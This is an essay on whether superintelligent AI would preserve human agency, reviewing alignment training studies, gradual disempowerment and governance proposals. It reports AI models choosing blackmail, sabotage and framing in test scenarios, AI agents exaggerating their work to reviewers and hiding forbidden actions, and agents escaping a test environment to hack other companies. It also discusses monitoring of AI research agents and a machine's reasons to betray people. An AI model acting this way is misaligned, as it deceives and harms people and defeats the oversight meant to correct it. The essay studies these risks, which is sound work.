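The best evidence that developers can teach good values comes from attempts to fix the blackmail problem in Anthropic's models. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company (2026), reports that the likely cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but the blackmail test gave the model an email account and let it act. The model seems to have treated this unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

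The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They then measured how often it took the harmful option in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
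| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI itself had no temptation to resist. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

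Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

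Training a model directly on situations like those in a test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models.

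In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reported less success with a similar method. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but when they acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI.

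The difference between the two companies' results may come from later training. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic tested whether the benefits lasted through training aimed at avoiding harm. Too little reading probably isn't the explanation, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of text and Anthropic saw a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. Perhaps good character lasts when later training reinforces it and fades when later training rewards only correct answers. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be worrying if true, because developers are rapidly expanding the training that rewards results.

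Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). On 3 December, seven months after the work on teaching Claude reasons, he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This does not contradict the earlier results, since some methods can generalise well even if most do not. But Anthropic was already using the better methods, and they have not prevented serious misbehaviour.

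Researchers also disagree about how well aligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most of them "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those an average person would reach, but he is very worried about future models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that play down problems in their work and sometimes convince reviewers that they have achieved things they have not.

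Both views could be accurate. A model may have admirable views about ethics and still have learned to exaggerate what it has done, because its training rewarded apparent success. Such exaggeration could be more dangerous in a superintelligence, because people would often be unable to check its work.

AI could also help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, so the agents could see from the scores whether a method had worked. Nobody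 has such a test for whether a superintelligence would pass up a chance to take control.

Overall, the evidence is encouraging about whether developers can give models good values, but much less encouraging about whether they can make those values reliable. It also comes from systems that have never had a good chance of taking over.

### Whether cooperation would still pay

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still treat them well if it gained by doing so. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how even selfish parties can benefit from cooperating if they expect to meet again. Suppose a machine gets 3 points in every round in which it cooperates with people. If it betrays them it gets 5 points once, but people never cooperate with it again, and it gets only 1 point in each later round. Cooperation pays if the chance of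 another round is at least

(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

As the machine grew stronger, it would depend less on people, so it would get more than 1 point without their help. If it could get 2.9 points without them, cooperating would be worthwhile only if the chance of another round were at least 95%. If it could get 3 or more, it would gain from betraying people no matter how long the relationship might have lasted.

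Something similar has happened between human societies. In the eighteenth century, Britain and France competed for alliances with Native American nations because they needed those nations' trade and warriors. In 1871, when the United States no longer needed them as allies, Congress ended treaty-making with them. People would be in an even weaker position against a superintelligence that could do everything they do with less land and energy.

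Caution might protect people for longer than trade would. A machine could not easily rule out that humans were still supervising it, or that its whole world was a simulation built to test it, a possibility Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If the machine thought that harming people carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, its expected loss from harming them would be about 2,200 times its loss from sparing them.

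This calculation fails if the machine has an equally strong reason to suspect that the test rewards ruthlessness, although people testing a new AI system would be much more likely to want kindness. The protection would also weaken as the machine became better at telling tests from reality. Caution gives a machine much more reason to keep people alive than to leave them in charge, since letting them overrule it could mean giving up far more than the little sunlight they need to survive.

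Machines' self-interest is most likely to protect people early on, while the machines still need them and are unsure of winning a conflict. People would have to use that time to build machines that want to treat them well for some other reason.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil hopes to avoid a conflict between people and superintelligence by making people part of it, so that they would not have to rely on its goodwill. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. He expects people to have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

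A superintelligence may well exist before people can merge with one, in which case they would already need to trust it, perhaps even to design the connection. Brain implants need surgery and long medical trials, while developers can improve AI software within weeks. The first implant that the company Neuralink placed in a person, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

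It is also unclear how much control the person would keep. If a merged mind were a million times more intelligent than the original brain, the brain might contribute about a millionth of the thinking. The brain could still supply the goals, but only if the much larger artificial part reliably pursued them, so developers would still have to solve the alignment problem. A direct connection to someone's brain might also make it unusually easy for a badly aligned system to change what that person wanted.

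Even a successful merger would not make anyone benevolent. Someone who used such a connection to become vastly more intelligent would have human values, but dictators have had human values too. People who could not or did not want to merge would depend on the goodwill of those who had.

### Machines that care like a parent

Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is a mistake to plan on dominating machines more intelligent than we are. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people once it became much more powerful than them.

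Under this proposal, one of the usual reasons for fear, that a machine would want to keep its present goals, becomes a reason for hope. A machine that truly cared about people would want to keep caring about them, just as most mothers would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children.

Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such a machine. Human mothers' care is rooted in hormones and a long evolutionary history, which AI systems lack. Anthropic's stories about kind and emotionally healthy AI characters are a small step in this direction, but they reduced bad behaviour without eliminating it. Maternal care describes what successful training would achieve, but nobody yet has a method that reliably achieves it.

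The comparison also suggests that people would have little say over their own lives. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Babies grow up and make their own decisions, but people might depend on a superintelligence permanently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's approach and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Parents also tend to put their own children first, so a maternal machine might look after its makers or their country at everyone else's expense.

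### Where the two camps disagree

Belief in objective moral truths divides optimists from pessimists less than the philosophical arguments might suggest. Someone who holds this belief can accept Dung's reply and still fear a machine that knows those truths and ignores them. People without the belief can still be optimistic if they expect developers to succeed in building a machine that cares about people.

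The disagreement about motivation matters more. Müller and Cannon think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would revise a senseless goal, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it could understand every objection to its goal and still keep it. Dung's argument supports the pessimists' view, at least for a machine that begins with no moral concern. But if developers could reliably give machines moral concern, nobody would have to rely on the machines to discover it on their own.

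Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about how well training works. Optimists can point out that a few million tokens of ethical advice changed a model's behaviour in situations quite unlike those in the advice. Pessimists can reply that Anthropic corrected the blackmail problem only in later models, after tests revealed it, and that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. The optimists would have a much stronger case if several generations of more capable models behaved well in new kinds of situation without new corrections. The incidents Lindsey describes suggest that this has not happened yet.

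## Could people lose their agency without a hostile machine?

Machines that never tried to harm anyone could still end human agency. AI systems could take over people's work one job at a time until companies and governments no longer needed people. Or a well-meaning superintelligence could look after everyone and make all the important decisions itself.

### How institutions could stop needing people

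Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how people could lose their influence without a takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so their leaders have had to keep people alive, fairly skilled and more or less willing to cooperate. People easily overlook how much influence this dependence gives them, because they have always had it.

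A company today needs workers, and most of its revenue ultimately comes from people who earn wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies employ fewer people, and households have less to spend. A company's best customers may then be other companies that want chips, electricity or AI services. A manager who kept human staff out of loyalty would lose business to a rival who didn't, so the change could happen without anybody planning it.

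Competition would push people to leave decisions to AI before AI could replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, a lawyer who insists on reading every document may lose clients to one who lets AI make the decisions and signs whatever it drafts.

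Culture has also depended on people, because a story, a slogan or a religion could spread only if people found it worth repeating. Beliefs that killed their followers tended to die out with them. This dependence has always protected people only weakly, as the history of religious wars shows. The protection would be weaker still if AI systems wrote most of what people read and served as companions to millions. The companies that run these systems could adjust them every day to hold attention, much faster than people could learn to resist.

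Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have often had to offer them something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women in February 1918, during a war that required mass armies and factory workers. A government that taxed data centres and policed the streets with machines would have less reason to bargain with its people.

Some oil-rich states already work a little like this. *Position* (2026), an argument for taxing the use of AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has relied mostly on oil money and needed its citizens' labour less. It also claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of people living comfortably without political power, since many Saudis live well but can't vote their rulers out. Norway stayed democratic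 after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969. Norway's case supports the paper's main recommendation, that people should secure a share of the income from AI while governments still need them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, your income might triple while the economy grew a hundredfold, so your share of the economy would fall by 97%. You could buy more of almost everything that machines can make, but other buyers would outbid you for land and anything else in fixed supply, including the attention of politicians. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford even food and housing.

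When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in others. Suppose a country's truck drivers lose their jobs to driverless trucks. They could once have stopped deliveries by going on strike, but now the trucks would keep running. They can ask the government for help, but it collects more tax from the fleet's owner than it ever did from them, and the owner can afford lobbyists. They can appeal to the public, but the public gets its news from AI systems run by a few large companies.

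### Handing AI research to AI

AI companies are already planning this kind of handover in their own laboratories. Piper (2026) points out in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to have AI do most of the work of building better AI. People would read AI-written reports on experiments that AI systems had designed and run, and try to check that the systems were still on task. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools internally rose a hundredfold in six months.

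Piper describes research teams of hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Suppose 200,000 agents each write one report a day, and 1,000 human researchers each read 16. The researchers would read only 8% of the reports, but if they chose them at random, they would still see about 16 examples a day of any fault that affected one report in a thousand.

Recognising the fault is harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. If researchers need another AI system to explain each report, reading more reports doesn't help much.

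Piper's title overstates the evidence. People still choose the research goals, and Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August. A company that can stop its agents and go back to an earlier model has delegated its research without losing control of it. But someone would first have to notice a reason to stop, and stopping would give rivals time to catch up.

Fast research also leaves less time for political decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that even a 24-hour limit would probably have led to a different and much riskier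 course. A president with 20 minutes and a superhuman adviser would probably do whatever the adviser recommended, keeping the legal authority to decide but hardly making the choice.

### One cent an hour

Economists often reply that people could always find paid work, because even the most capable worker can't do everything at once. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version of this argument in which a superintelligence has reason to trade with people, much as people might trade with ants.

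Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either writing 100 reports or designing chips worth $1,000. Each report then costs its owner $10 in lost chip design, so the owner would gain by paying a person less than $10 to write one, even if the person took an hour. This is comparative advantage, the same principle that made it worthwhile to trade hot dogs for buns.

The argument works because the owner has only one machine. If the owner can instead rent as many more as the work requires, at a cost of one cent per report, nobody has to give up any chip design to get more reports. No one will then pay a person more than a cent for an equally good report. A person who writes one an hour can earn about one cent an hour from it, and someone who learned to write ten times as fast would earn ten cents.

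The writer could look for other work but would meet the same limit wherever AI could do the job. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this limit to a model of the whole economy. In the model, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so people do best in jobs that machines need a great deal of computing to do. Some work, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, might be left entirely to people if the economy could grow without more of it. But that work would pay less than the cost of automating it, because employers would automate it if wages rose above that cost.

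Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about living standards. In the model, average real wages end up higher than they were before human-level AI, roughly because people could still produce for one another as they used to. Real wages can hold up even if pay falls to one cent an hour, provided prices fall far enough. Someone who once earned $30 an hour writing reports could buy ten loaves of bread at $3 each with an hour's pay. At one cent an hour, they could still buy ten if each loaf cost a tenth of a cent. AI might make baking and delivery almost free, but wheat needs land, which Restrepo's basic model doesn't include. If data centres and solar farms competed with wheat for the same fields, bread might not become nearly cheap enough.

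Even if wages stayed good, they would become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo's highest estimate of a brain's computing power is 10^18 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^27 for eight billion people. If the world's computers reached 10^30, human work would be worth less than 1% of the total. Their capacity is now about 10^21, so it would have to grow about eight-million-fold to match all human brains, or eight-thousand-fold on Restrepo's lowest estimate. On these figures, human labour could stay valuable for some time after machines were able to do all of it. In the long run, though, people could no longer gain influence by threatening to stop work.

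### Ownership, votes and redistribution

People who owned shares in AI companies would grow richer as the companies did and wouldn't need to work for wages, but most people own very little. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment. Shareholders who couldn't follow what their company was doing would have to trust its AI managers, and might eventually have only formal control. They would also rely on courts and police to enforce their property rights.

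*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper about liability for AI agents, proposes that governments tax AI companies and share out the money. It adds that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. It suggests that taxes might discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, since an AI system may have no clear sense of leisure.

Redistribution could keep people out of poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. A citizen whose whole income is a public payment can't look for another payer the way an employee can look for another employer, and the payment is safe only as long as voters can remove a government that cuts it.

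Governments no longer need pensioners' labour, yet many democracies have protected pensions better than other spending, largely because pensioners vote in large numbers. So political power does not depend entirely on being useful, and the case for gradual disempowerment may rely too heavily on the idea that it does. But pensioners also have allies, because most workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of an automated economy would have less reason to expect ever to live on public payments.

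Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, systems that would represent individual people in markets and politics. A good delegate could serve a tenant as well as an excellent lawyer would, and very few tenants have one now. But the tenant would probably still lose if the landlord could afford a thousand times as much computing power. A delegate also has to act on what its user wants. If people let it shape their opinions as well as act on them, it would represent them efficiently, but they would no longer be forming their own aims.

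### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight it. In these accounts, every reaction makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

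People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict long before anyone lost control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", because it would come from people expecting a technological one.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats displacement as inevitable. But people would lose many of their means of resistance as they were displaced. A strike threatens an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a tax revolt matters little to a government that gets its revenue from data centres. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still mild and fewer people see a reason to resist.

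### Freedom under a kind ruler

A well-meaning superintelligence might spare people all of these losses except the loss of control. Suppose it keeps everyone safe, healthy and rich, but nobody can follow its reasoning, refuse its decisions or replace it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky such machines might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said he would like that.

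Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a perfectly friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, like the pets of kind owners. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, whether or not they ever do. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Citizens under a government are free only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so in Sparrow's view it would dominate people.

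Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that anyone who accepted Sparrow's reasoning would also have to hope that no perfectly good God existed, since nobody could overthrow one. Luck then imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted people so badly that they set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In that case, Luck argues, a superintelligence able to stop them would be better than one that had to obey them. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

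The example is a convincing argument against unlimited freedom. But it doesn't show that the limits must come from a ruler nobody can remove, since courts and other countries can also stop atrocities, and people can hold them to account. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

Sparrow's standard may still be too strict. France or Germany could overrun Luxembourg within a day, yet Luxembourgers govern themselves. They can do so partly because an invader would face serious consequences, whereas a superintelligence with no rivals would not. But domination comes in degrees, and a machine that had long kept its promises would leave people freer than one that interfered every week.

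Such a machine might also widen people's real options. Someone who is dying of cancer at thirty, or who spends hours a day carrying water, has few choices, whatever their legal rights. A superintelligence that cured the disease or supplied running water would give them far more control over their own lives. If it valued self-government, it could explain the likely results of a law, let people vote on it and carry out their decision even when it disagreed. People would then have much of what they want from democracy, but only because the machine chose to respect their votes.

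### What people would forget how to do

People might be unable to take back control even if the machine allowed it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His example is E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to one another's lectures. When the machine breaks down, nobody knows how to repair it.

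Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or about ten years for each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. They did it because nothing would have kept working otherwise. Schools, grades and prizes reward that effort, and he thinks the habit of learning could decay quickly once it served no practical purpose.

He may be too pessimistic. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet millions of people still work hard to play better. People also learn the violin, although a recording would sound better. But very few would learn to maintain power grids for pleasure, and people would need such skills to manage without the machine.

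Ordinary cost-cutting could erode such skills much sooner. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies which replace junior staff with AI also remove the jobs in which people become experts. These companies save money immediately and notice the shortage of experts only years later, when the older ones retire and something goes wrong that the AI can't fix.

Russell argues that a properly designed machine would protect people's autonomy because people value it. It would sometimes refuse to tie people's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn. This could prevent enfeeblement, but the machine, like a parent, would decide which skills people should keep. People would also need the strength of mind to put up with its refusals.

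The Cosmos Institute essay *The Machine Stops*, named after Forster's story, compares AI to the "soft despotism" that Alexis de Tocqueville feared in the nineteenth century. Under soft despotism, a central power keeps people safe and comfortable while wearing away their independence. The essay suggests that people might lose the ability to recognise the danger before they noticed that anything was missing.

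### A world with nothing left to solve

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence is safe, people use it wisely, and no practical purpose requires human effort any more. He calls this a "post-instrumental" condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts it with older, "shallow" utopias, in which illness and scarcity remain but everyone has good health care and a fair share of goods.

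Bostrom's main concern is what would give such a life meaning. If you run to stay fit, a pill could keep you fit instead, and if you study to help other people, a machine could help them more. Arena Magazine's review of the book describes one answer he considers, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend wants something that only you can provide. If your friend wants a scarf that you knitted, a machine can't provide it, even if it knits better than you do. People already give one another purposes of this kind in games and family traditions, so there is no obvious reason why such purposes would run out.

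These purposes would give people something to do with their own lives, but no say over anything larger. The book largely sets this problem aside because, as a review quoted on Overcoming Bias points out, it assumes that AI does exactly what people ask. Someone would still have to tell the AI what to do, and people who had never needed to run anything might not know what to ask for.

Bostrom also expects human nature to become fully malleable, which would make agency harder to judge. A machine could end complaints about its rule by making people enjoy it. They might then live exactly as they wished, but the machine would have created those wishes. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues, in discussing chatbots, that a person can act effectively on values that are not really their own. People's satisfaction would not show whether they still had agency. A better test might be whether they could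 have come to want something else.

### Delegation that people can take back

People already leave many decisions to others whose work they don't understand. Few patients can check a surgeon's technique, and few voters have read a national budget. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system. But in ordinary delegation, people keep some way to change the goals and rules or give the job to someone else.

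| Who decides | Can people check the decisions? | Can they refuse them? | Can they take the job back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Partly, with a second opinion | Usually | Yes, by changing doctors |
| An elected government | Partly, through courts, the press and the opposition | Rarely as individuals | Yes, at an election |
| AI agents doing AI research today | Partly, by reading samples and repeating experiments | Yes | Yes, but rivals may gain ground |
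| A well-meaning superintelligence | Only as far as it explains them truthfully | Only if it lets them | Only if it lets them and they still have the skills |

People could freely agree to hand decisions to a superintelligence and still lose their agency for good. A patient under anaesthetic has no control for several hours, but agreed to the operation beforehand and can complain, sue or choose another surgeon afterwards. People who handed their decisions to a superintelligence might never regain control, and their grandchildren would never have agreed to give it up.

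### Would it matter if people were happy?

Some people would think it worthwhile to give up their agency for a better life. In Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a character anticipates the argument that people should not envy the machines that surpass them, because people would be "infinitely better off" as the inferior race. He rejects the idea with horror and says it is as shocking as the thought that humans had nonhuman ancestors. Many readers today accept that they had such ancestors, so horror alone may not be a good guide to whether the exchange is worthwhile.

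The case for putting welfare first is stronger than Butler's character allows. Most people had no part in making most of the rules they live under, and many don't vote even when they can. Parents might think losing their vote mattered very little if their child would otherwise have died of leukaemia. On this view, agency matters mainly because it helps people live well, and they could give it up if something else served them better.

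But even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want decisions that people can reverse. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that the machine's idea of a good life goes badly wrong, perhaps because it has altered itself or misunderstood a new generation. Over five centuries, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If people couldn't replace the machine, a failure that might have lasted a decade could become permanent. But the power to replace it is also dangerous, because the people or a would-be dictator might exchange a good machine for a bad one. Anyone who judges by welfare alone therefore has to decide whether the machine or the people are more likely to make an irreversible mistake.

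## Can people still choose whether superintelligence is built?

People could probably still prevent anyone from building superintelligence, because building it would take enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make. But no single company or country can make that choice for everyone else, and governments have barely begun to set up ways to decide together.

### Vinge's argument that nobody could prevent it

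Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected the same pressure to defeat safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous machines.

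The argument assumes that the advantage is large, that someone will always want it, and that nobody can stop everyone who wants it. Vinge didn't explain why governments that were all terrified of superintelligence could not agree to prevent it. The advantage is also hard to reconcile with his view that such a machine would be nobody's tool, because a company that lost control of its superintelligence would gain nothing over its rivals.

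Suppose two companies get 6 points each if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, they get 4 each. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

Now suppose that any race might end in a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. If the chance of disaster is above 40%, racing alone is worth less than 6 points on average, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice. Inspections could then help a lot, because each company would be willing to hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing the same. But companies whose leaders put the chance of disaster at 5% would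 still want to race.

### Technologies that people have held back

Countries can sometimes ban a technology without someone else developing it first. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Dozens of countries have banned it, and there is no good evidence that anyone has done it. However, human cloning is an imperfect precedent for superintelligence, because a cloned child would bring a country no military advantage and a company little profit.

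Nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether countries can hold back a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975. Only nine do today, partly because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find. But most countries that built the weapons have kept them, and a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building even one.

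The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its biological weapons a few years before the treaty and did not go back to them. It could do without them even while its rival cheated because it still had nuclear weapons.

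These cases refute Vinge's general rule, but none of them involved a technology as profitable as AI, so they are only modest evidence that people could hold back superintelligence.

### Competitors and chips

Companies can stop training models for short periods. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A long pause by one company would be much harder to sustain, because its rivals would catch up.

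Some of those rivals publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues, put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones. If all the companies with closed models stopped and the others continued, the lead might last only about four months. It could last longer if the others depend on copying methods that the leading companies have already shown to work.

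The best reason to think that governments could enforce a limit is that so few companies supply advanced chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. A handful of governments acting together could keep track of most of the chips. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause automated AI research in particular.

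A fixed limit on computing power would weaken over time as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given performance. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, has criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to AI above a cutoff of 10^25 calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that this is about a hundredth of the figure for leading models. On that estimate, if the computing power needed fell threefold each year, a developer could match today's leading models below the cutoff in a little over four years, or in about two and a half if it fell sixfold. A lower cutoff would remain effective for longer but affect more small developers.

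### Refusing to build it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak were among those who signed.

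Of the main proposals, this one would best preserve the public's power to refuse superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it safe. But the one-sentence statement leaves open who would judge whether there was a consensus and how anyone would enforce the ban. Banning only superintelligence itself would also be risky. If companies could build everything just short of it, automated research might get them to superintelligence within months, perhaps before a regulator noticed. A workable ban would probably have to restrict the automation of AI research too.

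*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a less absolute proposal from OpenAI's leaders. In a memo of 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warn that even perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Under this plan people could refuse each further step, but only if someone independent of the companies decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

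### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 within about a day. The signatories warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

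In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted governments to be able to order a slowdown later, and did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of 90% or more. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in a similar way about its safety.

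Employees can also refuse to do the work. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. A company that still needs its researchers has to take that seriously, but it will need them less as AI does more of the research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and has since made the most detailed proposals for slowing down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the risks of advanced AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from and that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give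 outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries agree on limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases, which would let it refuse a particular model. The waiting period alone would preserve only the power to slow development.

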